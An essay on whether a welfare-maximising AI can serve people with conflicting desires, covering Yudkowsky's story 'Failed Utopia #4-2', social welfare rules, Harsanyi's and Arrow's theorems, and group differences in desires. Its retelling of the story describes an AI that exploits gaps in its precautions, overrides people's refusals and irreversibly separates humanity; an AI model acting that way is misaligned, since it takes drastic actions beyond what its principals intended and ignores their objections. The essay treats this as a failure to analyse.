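# Can one utopia serve people whose desires conflict? Shared worlds, group worlds and individual worlds

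## What is the problem, and where does it come from?

Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked what would happen if people built an AI far more capable than themselves and gave it the task of making human lives go as well as possible. Much of that discussion is about whether the AI would do what its builders meant. But even if it did, it is unclear whether it could give everybody a good life at once or would have to favour some people over others, because people's desires sometimes conflict.

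Suppose a hundred people live around a lake. Fifty want silence and still water, and fifty want to race motorboats. Whichever side the AI takes, fifty people go without. A compromise, such as allowing boats on alternate days, gives everyone about half of what they want. If the AI can dig a second lake, the conflict goes away.

Now suppose the AI sorts residents by age instead of asking what each one wants. Of the fifty older residents, thirty-five want quiet; of the fifty younger ones, thirty-five want boats. Sending the old to a quiet lake and the young to a loud one suits seventy people, compared with fifty if everyone shared one lake. The other thirty get the wrong lake, including fifteen older people who love boats. If the AI had gone by each person's own wishes, two lakes would have been enough to give all hundred the kind they wanted. Even then, a married couple in which one races boats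 and the other likes quiet might rather live together on a lake that is wrong for one of them than live apart.

### Desires, welfare and worlds

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, and it is satisfied when that thing is so, even if the person never finds out. Someone who wants a faithful spouse but has an unfaithful one has an unsatisfied desire, however contented they feel. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. On one old view, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, while on a rival view it consists of having one's desires satisfied. The two views mostly agree, since people tend to enjoy getting what they want, but they differ when something a person does not want would make that person happier.

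A value maximiser is an agent that ranks possible worlds by one number and brings about the highest-ranked world it can reach. The number could be total pleasure or a count of people who get what they want, as with the fifty, seventy and hundred residents above. A person's world is the whole set of conditions that person lives in. People may share one with everyone, with a group or with no one, so each lake is a world. Tailoring means fitting a world to the desires of one person or one group. A coarse cluster is a large group that the maximiser treats as if all its members wanted what the average member wants, which is how the AI at the lake treated the old and the young.

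### The story of the divided species

In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a short essay and a short story in which the groups with conflicting desires are men and women. They belong to his series on what would make a future worth living in. *Sex & Gender*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts both texts, dates the essay to 20 January and the story, "Failed Utopia #4-2", to 21 January.

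Stephen Grass, who has a wife and a daughter, wakes in a windowless stone cell. Gravity is weak, his body is younger, a fingertip he lost long ago has come back, and his wedding ring is missing. With him are a weeping woman, more beautiful than anyone he has met, and a withered figure, an AI that explains what has happened. A programmer, whom it calls a fool who was very nearly wise, raised it in secret and gave it one wish, that people should be happy. He knew the tales of wishes that go wrong, so he added 107 precautions. He made the AI never want to lie, never want to arrange lives from outside and, above all, never want to tamper with human minds. The AI then grew up over about three hours, sooner than he expected.

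Most people would welcome much of what the AI has done. It has reversed Stephen's ageing, set guards in the air that prevent killing, made his body repair any lesser injury, and put him in a mild country where food is easy to gather, though there is no industry and no fast travel or communication. But the AI also believes that men and women can make each other only "somewhat happy", even the rare couples who truly love each other. It thinks that what each sex wants in a partner is too different from what the other sex is like, and that only altering people's minds could close the gap. So it has moved all the men to a habitat on Mars and all the women somewhere very far away, and created new partners for both. It calls the men's partners verthandi. The weeping woman is one of them. She is conscious, came into existence five minutes earlier, and protests that she would never have done this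 to anyone.

Stephen's objections change nothing, because the AI can already predict every argument he will offer. It knows that people would have wanted a different program if they had foreseen the consequences, but nobody programmed it to care about that, and its list of prohibitions doesn't include overriding a person's refusal. It expects both halves of humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week. As a precaution, the AI must cease to exist once 90 per cent of human beings have asked for its death. The count is at 89.8 per cent when Stephen adds his request, and the AI vanishes moments later, but everything it has done stays in place. It had predicted that Stephen would need decades to acquire the means to reach his wife, Helen, and that she would not stay faithful to him that long.

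The AI's plan follows fairly directly from its instructions. It aims to make people happy, but it cannot change what they want in a partner because it is banned from altering minds. It believes that no existing man or woman can fully supply what the other wants, and it can create new people. Replacing everyone's partner is therefore the large gain in happiness still open to it, and distance presumably keeps people from going back to the old one. The ban on altering minds sounds like the most humane of the 107 precautions, and it is the one that leads the AI to change who people live with instead of what they want.

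Whether Stephen is better off depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, and the forecast is right, his life goes better on Mars. If it is satisfied desire, the answer depends on whether we count the desires he has in the cell, which the AI overrides, or the ones he will have in twenty years, which it may satisfy completely. The AI doesn't have to settle this, because the wish it follows mentions only happiness.

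### The essay behind it

In the companion essay, *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky reaches a similar separation without anyone being forced. He starts from a chat-room joke that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would vastly improve most people's standard of living. He partly accepts this as a minimum, since a grand vision of the future ought to be at least that much fun. But he objects to the catgirls, by which he means artificial romantic partners with no inner life. He argues that love between two people is about the most complicated thing human beings do, because each has to deal with another mind and gets caught up in what it feels. If people got that pleasure from something that feels nothing, human life would become simpler, a loss he ranks with losing boredom or sympathy.

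Yudkowsky acknowledges that the present arrangement does not work well. Men and women need each other to reproduce, but their reproductive interests conflict in large ways, and evolution did not shape either sex to make the other happy. He grants that men differ among themselves, as do women, but argues that the distributions of their desires don't match. For example, a graph of how often men would like to have sex would differ from the same graph for women, and he expects similar mismatches on many other dimensions. He therefore describes the species as having "a statistical sex problem". Each person may well have an ideal partner somewhere, but other people want that partner too.

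From there he finds it easy to imagine men retreating to their artificial partners and women to theirs, until two new species live on opposite sides of the galaxy. He finds this "kind of sad" and sees it as running away from the problem. He would prefer a few small psychological changes in both sexes, which he bets would remove most of the needless frustration. He would like humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but he admits that he cannot quite show why someone who doesn't share this wish should be bound by it.

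The admission matters because the essay's version of the split is much harder to condemn than the story's. One can object to the AI on Mars because it overrode Stephen and because it created a conscious being to complement him. Neither objection applies when everyone leaves willingly and the partners feel nothing. People still lose one another's company, but some would not feel that as a loss. One reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* wrote that people should separate if they are happier that way, and cheered secession. Another replied that separating brings only happiness, whereas working through a difference also brings the satisfaction of having solved something difficult. That is a fair point about moderate difficulties, but it will not persuade someone who has tried for years and is tired of it.

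### What readers made of it

Many readers thought the AI had divided humanity in the wrong way. One complained that the story seems written as if there were exactly two genders, everyone were heterosexual, and people had no use for the other sex apart from romance. There is no mention in the story of where gay and bisexual people went. A gay man doesn't need a planet without women to be happy with a man, and if he has close women friends, the move separates him from them.

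The same complaint applies to straight people. The same reader added that a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls, and the story mentions no female colleagues, board-game rivals or hockey teammates. Other readers brought up siblings, parents and children. One woman expected to still care about her father in her fifties or sixties, and could not see why an ideal partner would make her stop missing him. The AI sorted people by romantic desire alone, but moving them also cut them off from the other people they cared about. It sent Stephen's daughter, Lisa, away with her mother, although its theory of romantic mismatch is no reason to separate a father from his child.

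Defenders of the story replied that this is deliberate. The AI is supposed to be wrong, the title calls its utopia a failure, and the action covers perhaps ten minutes in the life of one married man in shock. That seems right about the story, but it is a weaker defence of the essay, where Yudkowsky writes in his own voice and still describes the whole difficulty as one between two sexes.

Many readers had the opposite reaction and asked what was supposed to be bad. Nobody on Mars ages or dies by violence, everyone has a partner made to suit them, and the sexes can meet again in a few decades if they choose. One reader called it an "epic improvement" on the present. Another said that people without happy marriages get a pretty good deal, and doubted that ninety per cent of humanity would ever ask for the AI's death. A reader named Davis found the possibility of reunion the most horrifying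 part, because by the time anyone can build a spaceship they will be too contented to want to go. A later reply to Davis said that the change is not a Pareto improvement, because some people are worse off by their own judgment. It might still be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, which requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle.

Yudkowsky was surprised, and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected that readers were being contrarian, and might have attacked the story if he had called it a successful utopia. He also wondered whether women would have been as content with the companion story, in which Helen wakes beside her own made-to-order partner. Yet he said he would probably press a button that swapped the present world for the one in the story, because people are dying now and the swap would leave more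 time to build a better AI. He liked a reader's name for such a place, a "mehtopia", meaning a future much better than the present but much worse than it could have been.

So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who would accept Mars are mostly comparing it with life in 2009, while Yudkowsky is comparing it with the best that a powerful AI could do. His comparison is the relevant one for judging a value maximiser, which is meant to bring about the best world it can reach, not just one better than the present.

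### From two worlds to one for each person

If men and women each get their own world because their desires conflict, who else should get one? Readers of the story asked this almost at once. One asked whether the small number of people who differ from typical humans as much as men and women differ from each other would get their own planets too. Another noticed that if the AI separates people to keep them from everyone they might otherwise fall in love with, a planet of gay men defeats the purpose, and each of them needs a planet to himself. A third made the same point about bisexual people and added that the AI could keep subdividing humanity along arbitrarily small distinctions.

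A reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* stated the problem most generally, without limiting it to romance. People differ in politics, religion, food and every other preference, and any or all of these differences could divide them. Artificial lovers are one case of a wider failure, which the reader called "an echo chamber for every mind". The reader would let people explore such places, provided they know what their companions really are and keep a safe way back to the world of other minds.

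The argument these readers extended is roughly that when two groups want things no shared world can give to both, an AI that aims to satisfy people as far as possible can build separate worlds, and therefore should. The argument doesn't depend on the groups being men and women. It applies equally to men who want a quiet life and men who want adventure, and then to any two adventurers who still disagree. The splitting stops only when the members of each group no longer want anything incompatible, which may take many rounds. Every yes-or-no question on which people differ doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. Ten questions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty-three give about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Real desires are correlated, so the number of worlds needed would be smaller than this suggests, but it would certainly be much larger than two.

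One can read this as a refutation. If a separate world for every person is a terrible idea, then the argument that leads there is flawed, and it was already flawed when it led to Mars. One can also read it as a recommendation, in which case the AI's mistake was to stop too early, like the AI at the lake that went by age. The second reading fits the story slightly better. Yudkowsky told readers that he had imagined the verthandi as having personalities, and that men sometimes reject one, who then moves on. So each man gets a partner more or less suited to him individually, on a planet suited only to men in general.

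The steps are not quite alike, though. Dividing humanity by sex took Helen and Lisa from Stephen but left him the company of other men. Each further division would cut more ties, until the last cut all of them, and would probably improve the fit by less if the largest conflicts were settled first. Someone could therefore consistently accept an early division and refuse a later one, if they can say how much fit is worth how much company. By that standard Stephen would have refused even the first. He wants Helen most, so a world that fitted him better than Mars would include her, whether or not it was the world that suited her best.

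## What does a value maximiser do when no single world is best for everyone?

Stephen's best world includes Helen, but hers may not include him. If an AI cannot give both of them their best world, it has to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain, and the instruction to maximise human welfare does not specify how. Each person has a level of welfare, but a world has one only after somebody chooses a rule for combining the individual levels, and different rules rank the same worlds differently.

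### Adding, multiplying, or looking at the worst off

Write u₁(x) for the first person's welfare in world x, u₂(x) for the second person's, and so on up to n people. The AI could then score a world in any of these ways:

- the sum: W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)
- the minimum: W(x) = the smallest of u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)
- the product: W(x) = u₁(x) × u₂(x) × … × uₙ(x)

Adding is the rule of classical utilitarianism, in which the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. Economists call the rule based on the minimum "maximin" because it makes the lowest level as high as possible. The political philosopher John Rawls built a version of it into his theory of justice. The rule of multiplying comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, where each number is what a person gains compared with having no agreement. One very low number makes the whole product low, so this rule also favours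 the badly off, though less strictly than maximin does.

Suppose 100 people have to share one world. Sixty do well in world A, forty do well in world B, and world C is a compromise. The product has dozens of digits, so the table gives its hundredth root, which ranks the worlds in the same order.

| World | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Sum | Minimum | Product (root) | Sum with the 40 people's scale doubled |
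|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 680 | 2 | 5.3 | 760 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 520 | 2 | 3.8 | 920 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 600 | 6 | 6 | 840 |
| Groups live apart | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,400 |

If everyone must share one world, A has the highest total welfare, while C has the highest minimum and the highest product. Doubling the welfare numbers of the forty gives B the highest total. Whether that is right depends on the reason for doubling. If the forty feel everything twice as strongly, the original numbers were wrong. But if the AI has only measured their welfare in smaller units, the sixty lose the world they preferred even though nobody's welfare in any of the worlds has changed.

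The other rules have similar weaknesses. Doubling doesn't affect the product's ranking, because it multiplies every world's score by the same amount. But if we add 10 to everyone's welfare in every world, the product switches from C to A (by 16.3 to 16 on the table's scale), while the sum's ranking doesn't change. So the product needs a meaningful zero point for welfare. Doubling doesn't change maximin's result here, but if we quadruple the forty's welfare numbers, the lowest level in A becomes 8 and maximin ranks A above C.

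When the groups can live apart, everyone gets 10. None of these rules ranks any other outcome higher, whatever the units, so the AI doesn't need to settle the dispute.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

For a long time utilitarians simply took adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for it in 1955, when Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from premises that do not mention adding welfare. They concern prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory says that one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a prospect is better when the probability-weighted average of its utilities is higher. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem, it assumes that:

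1. the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory;
2. the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too;
3. if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the Pareto condition).

The conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum, W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with a positive weight for each person.

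In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example to show why this follows. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has overall value *w*, and the reverse has overall value *v*. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the overall ranking must follow Ann's, so an apple for her is worth *aw* overall. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv* overall when Ann gets a coconut.

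In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall. If x is the overall value of Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry, then x/2 = aw/2 + sv/2, so x = aw + sv.

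If the hundred people's numbers are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, the same reasoning implies that C can never be the single best choice, whatever the weights. A coin toss between A and B is worth 6 to each person, the same as C, so the toss and C are equally good overall. But a toss between two worlds cannot be better than the better of the two, so A or B must be at least as good as C. Anyone who prefers C has to reject one of the premises or deny that the numbers are utilities of this kind.

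People have done both. After the toss, either forty or sixty people are stuck at 2, while in C nobody is. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself can therefore say that C is better, even though no individual would prefer it beforehand. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for prospects. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, likewise argue that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's sum may overlook distribution.

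Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how good gambles are for people, and nothing in the theorem guarantees that they rise in proportion to welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, the sum still favours A, but only by about 246 to 245. If it is the logarithm, the sum favours C, because adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem ties an attitude to inequality to an attitude to risk. Within Harsanyi's framework, an AI that gives priority to the badly off must also hold that a gamble with someone's welfare is worse for them than getting its average outcome for certain. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" never picked out one precise scale, so he was entitled to supply one. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and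 Mongin (2015) instead start from an observer who already adds up welfare in the older sense. They show that if this observer's ranking extends to gambles in the way Harsanyi requires, anyone else who meets his conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum.

The theorem allows any positive weights, and the best world depends on which weights are used. Suppose each of the sixty has a weight of 1 and each of the forty has a weight of k. World A is best if k is below 1.5, B is best if k is above 1.5, and all three worlds score 720 if k is exactly 1.5. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the assumptions that welfare is comparable between people and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which people have which welfare levels. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, that observer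 expects 6.8 from A, 6 from C and 5.2 from B. Rawls placed people behind a similar veil of ignorance but thought they would choose by maximin, which picks C because its worst-off people do better than those in A or B.

Declining to compare people does not let an AI avoid the question of how strongly the forty feel. If it satisfies Harsanyi's premises and builds A, it still acts as if k were at most 1.5.

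### What rankings alone cannot tell

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, and asked in 1951 what one could do without them. If the AI knows only the order in which each person ranks the worlds, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups live around a lake. From best to worst, the first ranks quiet, boats, fishing; the second ranks boats, fishing, quiet; and the third ranks fishing, quiet, boats. Two groups prefer quiet to boats, two prefer boats to fishing, and two prefer fishing to quiet, so whatever the AI chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

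Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, he required a procedure that

- works for every possible combination of individual rankings,
- always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle,
- ranks one option above another whenever everyone does,
- has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail, and
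- ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

Comparable strengths of desire help because rankings don't show how much better one world is than another. The sixty rank the worlds A, C, B and the forty rank them B, C, A, whether C is worth 9 to everyone, which would make it an excellent compromise, or only 3, which would make it a poor one. A procedure that uses only the rankings must treat the two cases alike. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person feels is still not enough if each person's scale is separate from everyone else's. The AI could then double the numbers of the forty without contradicting anything it knew. Once the scales are comparable, both the sum and maximin satisfy the other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider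 richer information of this sort the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

Another way out is to drop Arrow's last condition and rescale everyone's scores so that their best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. In the example, A then scores 60, C scores 50 and B scores 40, and doubling anyone's original numbers makes no difference. But suppose the AI adds to its list a world D that it could never build, worth 26 to each of the sixty and 2 to each of the forty. The difference between A and B now looks small to the sixty compared with what D would offer them, so their scores for A and C shrink. B gets 40, C gets 30 and A gets 20, which reverses the ranking of the worlds the AI can build. This is a problem for an AI that can imagine almost anything, because its choice could depend on which impossible worlds it lists. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues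 that this method still makes comparisons between people, because it treats the gap between each person's best and worst options as a common measure. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, is more willing to give up Arrow's last condition, and attributes the condition to the uncritical use of logical positivism in economics.

Baccelli shows that product-type rules also avoid the problem, without a common unit or any change to that condition. As we saw above, these rules require a real zero for welfare, and everyone's welfare has to be above it.

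Majority voting can give a consistent ranking even when people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears deciding how hot to make a shared pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, with hot as his second choice. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it gets from that bear's favourite temperature, so majority voting gives a consistent ranking with warm at the top. Separate bowls, as in the fairy tale, would still suit Papa and Mama better, because each could have the temperature they want.

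### What it takes to compare people

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that maximising the sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as how much two friends would each enjoy a spare concert ticket, while maximin requires comparing levels to find out who is worst off. He thinks people make both kinds of comparison by estimating what a given position would be like for someone with certain traits. In principle one function, V(position, traits), covers everybody, because the same psychological laws apply to everybody. We know that function poorly, and our guesses are worst for people whose culture and background differ from ours. Harsanyi replies to Arrow that a judgment can easily be mistaken and still be meaningful.

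He allows that we may be unable to settle some cases. If other people claim to get great joy from abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really do or are deceiving themselves. A very capable AI would presumably know V far better than anyone does now, which would remove many errors, but it would still need a unit for comparing people's gains. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* favours the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, on this measure, someone who notices finer differences gains more from the same improvement. If the forty were twice as discerning as the sixty, their measured gains would double and the AI would build B. Some people will accept that result and others will find it unfair, and more knowledge of psychology would not obviously settle who is right.

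Harsanyi's 1955 paper recommends assuming that people are alike when there is no evidence otherwise. In one example, a difference in sex is no reason by itself to suppose that one person has a greater capacity for satisfaction than another, though Harsanyi thinks the presumption of equal capacity is somewhat weaker here than for two people with no observable differences. An AI that followed this advice would use the same scale for men and women while allowing that they might want different things.

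### Does maximising make everyone live alike?

An agent that maximises a single number need not impose a single way of life, because the number describes a whole arrangement in which people can live very differently. If the AI can choose each person's conditions separately, and each person cares only about their own, the total is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ). The AI maximises this total by maximising each term. If Bob prefers strawberries to apples, giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry scores higher than giving both of them apples. So when tastes differ and variety takes no extra resources, giving everyone the same conditions produces a lower total than the AI could achieve.

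In the example, sharing A gives a total 320 points lower than living apart. The AI would choose A only if something prevented separation or lowered its total. Suppose land is scarce, and dividing it lowers what each person gets in their preferred world from 10 to 6.5. An AI maximising the sum would then choose sharing A, by 680 to 650. An AI using maximin or the product would still choose living apart, since 6.5 is more than the 6 that everyone gets in C.

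Other people can be an obstacle too. Harsanyi's proof, like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of it, assumes that one person's outcome can be combined freely with anyone else's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this as a simplification, because ethical theory can consider merely possible cases, but concede that it may fail in practice. Fleurbaey and Mongin draw a related distinction between private goods, where throwing away one person's share doesn't affect anyone else's welfare, and public goods, which everyone shares. A mild climate is a public good for the people who live in it. A marriage fits neither category easily, since Stephen can't have Helen's company while she lives on another planet. Desires about how strangers live also cause trouble. Sen has shown that they can make respecting unanimous preferences conflict with leaving each person a private sphere of choice.

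An AI might also impose uniformity out of ignorance. If it knows that most of a group prefers A but cannot tell which members don't, it may best satisfy its own values by putting them all in A, as the AI at the lake did when it went by age.

### Objections from the separateness of persons

Some philosophers think that adding up welfare across people is a mistake even when the numbers are right. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of a visit to the dentist. It is sensible to put up with some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to cases where one person suffers and another benefits. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In world A, forty people give up 4 points each compared with C so that sixty others can gain 4 each.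 No single person enjoys all 680 points, and the forty get nothing in return. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, describes a related charge, that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness.

R. M. Hare, quoted in the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), answered that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, which is what utilitarianism requires. *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (Hirose 2013) also rejects the claim that adding across people ignores their separateness. The numbers give this side some support. If the AI chooses C instead of A, each of the sixty loses 4 points, and they are separate people too, who get nothing in return. When people have to share a world, someone loses out for someone else's sake whichever world the AI builds. A defender of C therefore needs a further reason, such as the claim that a loss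 matters more when it leaves someone at 2 than when it leaves them at 6. That view is reasonable, but an AI that acts on it can still be a value maximiser, using maximin or the product instead of the sum.

Robert Nozick's objection goes further, because he thinks people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, however high the resulting score. He wrote that using a person for another's benefit fails to respect that they are a separate person with a life of their own. He would therefore object to sending Stephen to Mars even if every forecast in the story came true. A utilitarian can reply that Nozick's rule forbids some acts that would leave everyone better off, and that it gives little guidance when nobody yet has a claim to anything. If the hundred people already live in C, moving the forty into A against their will wrongs them. If the AI is choosing the first world any of them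 will live in, someone has to say what each person is entitled to before rights can rule anything out.

One can also combine the two approaches by letting the AI maximise only among worlds it can reach without violating anyone's rights. The programmer in Yudkowsky's story tried something like this with his list of precautions.

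## How much does a person's group tell us about what that person wants?

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that men and women want different things on many dimensions at once, and the AI in his story treats this as a reason to house them apart. But people's desires can reveal which group they belong to even when the group explains very little of what any of them wants. An AI that considered only how easily it could tell two groups apart would greatly overestimate the benefit of separating them.

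### Forty small differences

Suppose two equally large groups differ in 40 desires, such as how much company people like and how warm they want the weather to be. Each desire is a position on a scale, and the positions of each group's members follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of the members lie within one unit of their group's average. The two groups' averages are half a unit apart on every scale. Within each group the desires are independent, so members who like company are no more likely than the group's other members to like warm weather.

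The average for everybody lies halfway between the two group averages, a quarter of a unit from each. Squaring that distance gives the variation that comes from the groups, 0.25² = 0.0625. The variation among members of the same group is 1, which makes the total 1.0625. The between-group share is the part of all this variation that group membership explains, and here it is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6 per cent. For two equal groups whose averages are d units apart, the same steps give

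share = d² / (d² + 4).

Now suppose the AI knows a person's desires and has to guess their group. If it knows only one desire, it does best to pick the group with the nearer average, and it is right about 60 per cent of the time. With all 40 desires it does much better, because the small clues add up. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the two groups' averages across all the scales is D = 0.5 × √40, or about 3.16 units. The AI still picks the nearer average, and it is wrong only when a person lies more than D/2 from their own group's average in the direction of the other group's. That happens to about 6 people in 100, so the AI is right about 94 per cent of the time.

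To compare ways of building worlds, suppose each world has one setting for each desire, and a person's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want, added up over all the desires. The best single world uses everyone's average and gives an average loss of 40 × 1.0625 = 42.5 per person. A world for each group reduces this to 40 × 1 = 40, and a world for each person reduces it to zero. Separating the groups therefore removes 2.5 of 42.5, which is 6 per cent again. When loss is measured this way, the proportion that group worlds can remove always equals the between-group share.

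Compare a single desire on which the groups' averages are three units apart.

| | 40 desires, half a unit apart | One desire, three units apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI guesses the group correctly | 94% | 93% |
| Between-group share | 6% | 69% |
| Loss per person in one shared world | 42.5 | 3.25 |
| Loss per person in group worlds | 40 | 1 |
| Loss per person in individual worlds | 0 | 0 |

The AI can identify people's groups almost equally well in both cases, but group worlds solve most of the problem in one case and hardly any of it in the other.

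The members themselves might favour separation in both cases. In the 40-desire case, about 79 per cent of people are better off in their own group's world than in the shared one, so a referendum on separating would pass easily. But the typical person who gained would still be nearly as far from an ideal life as before, and this predicted vote doesn't account for friends and relatives in the other group.

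Squaring the distances is a choice that makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. With plain distance across all 40 scales, group worlds in the first example remove only about 3 per cent of the loss. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the contrast between the two columns.

### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning comes from a dispute about human genes. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, used surveys of populations around the world to calculate how much of the diversity in each of 17 genes lay within single populations, such as the Danes or the Kikuyu. The average was 85.4 per cent. Differences between populations within the same conventionally defined race accounted for another 8.3 per cent, and differences between races for the remaining 6.3 per cent. Lewontin concluded that racial classification has virtually no genetic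 significance. Winther (2021), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, found that Lewontin had made calculation errors for every gene and understated the share for race, but the dispute doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted this kind of analysis but rejected the conclusion. He imagined a gene variant that 30 per cent of people carry in one population and 70 per cent carry in another. For that gene, 84 per cent of the variation lies within the populations, and guesses of a person's population from it are wrong 30 per cent of the time. With 100 such genes, members of one population carry about 30 of the variants and members of the other about 70, with a standard deviation of less than 5 in each. Counting the variants then identifies almost everyone's population correctly, although 84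 per cent of the variation still lies within the populations.

Lewontin measured how much of the genetic variation among people is explained by their population. Edwards later showed that this is a poor guide to how reliably many genes together can reveal a person's population. Lewontin's measure is the relevant one for an AI deciding whether to build a world for each group. But both wrote about genes, so applying the argument to desires goes beyond their work.

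Edwards's explanation of why the populations separate so well suggests one way that step could fail. Adding up the 100 genes gives a single number on which the two populations barely overlap, while other ways of combining the genes show little difference. The same is true of the 40 desires. If we add up each person's positions on the 40 scales, scoring every scale so that the same group averages higher, the between-group share of the total is about 71 per cent. So if people's welfare depended only on that total, group worlds would remove most of the loss. This seems unlikely for most desires, because someone who gets too much noise and too little company still doesn't have what they want, even if the two cancel out in the total.

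Correlations between desires can also make the AI worse at guessing a person's group without changing the between-group share. If the 40 desires were really one desire asked about 40 times, the AI would guess the group correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but the between-group share would still be 6 per cent.

### Men and women in personality tests

Researchers disagree about sex differences in much the same way. In 2005 the psychologist Janet Hyde, in *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, collected 46 meta-analyses, each pooling many earlier studies. She expressed each difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations, which is d in the formula above. Of the 124 differences she could classify, 30 per cent were no larger than 0.1 and another 48 per cent were no larger than 0.35. A difference of 0.35 gives a between-group share of 3 per cent. According to The Argument's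 *The forbidden truth about sex differences*, a 2015 follow-up drew on more than 20,000 studies and 12 million people and again found small differences overall. Much of Hyde's list concerns abilities and behaviour, such as arithmetic and throwing, so it is only indirect evidence about desires.

Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012), in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, objected that looking at traits one at a time hides how far apart the sexes are overall. They used the answers of 10,261 Americans, about half of them women, to a 185-item questionnaire that measures 15 personality traits, such as warmth, dominance and perfectionism. The answers came from a 1993 study meant to represent the adult population. On a typical trait, men and women differed by 0.26 standard deviations. But the distance D between the average man and the average woman across all 15, allowing for correlations among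 them, was 1.49. Correcting for measurement error raised the typical difference to 0.44 and D to 2.71.

They describe a distance of 2.71 as an overlap of 10 per cent, meaning that two bell curves share 10 per cent of the total area they cover. W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, a textbook page, uses a different measure of overlap, which gives about 18 per cent for the same distance. Irwing told a reporter that, psychologically, men and women are "almost a different species", which is close to what Yudkowsky's essay imagines them becoming.

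The between-group share gives a very different impression of the same data. If every trait counts equally, the share for the 15 corrected differences is about 11 per cent. Most of that comes from one trait, Sensitivity, which ranges from tough-minded and practical to tender-minded and sentimental. Without Sensitivity, the share is about 4 per cent, though D is still 1.71.

In a more recent comparison, *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* (2026), Cho, Chen and Wallraven trained several machine-learning models to predict whether people had described themselves as male or female. One dataset had 44,324 people's scores on 15 similar traits, and the other had 18,062 people's scores on the "Big Five", a common list of broad personality traits. The people had volunteered online by 2014, so they may not be typical.

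| Personality data | Distance D | Sex guessed correctly | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues, raw scores | 1.49 | 77% | 4% |
| The same, corrected for measurement error | 2.71 | 91% | 11% |
| The same, corrected and without Sensitivity | 1.71 | 80% | 4% |
| Cho and colleagues, 15 traits | 1.11 | about 73% | 2% |
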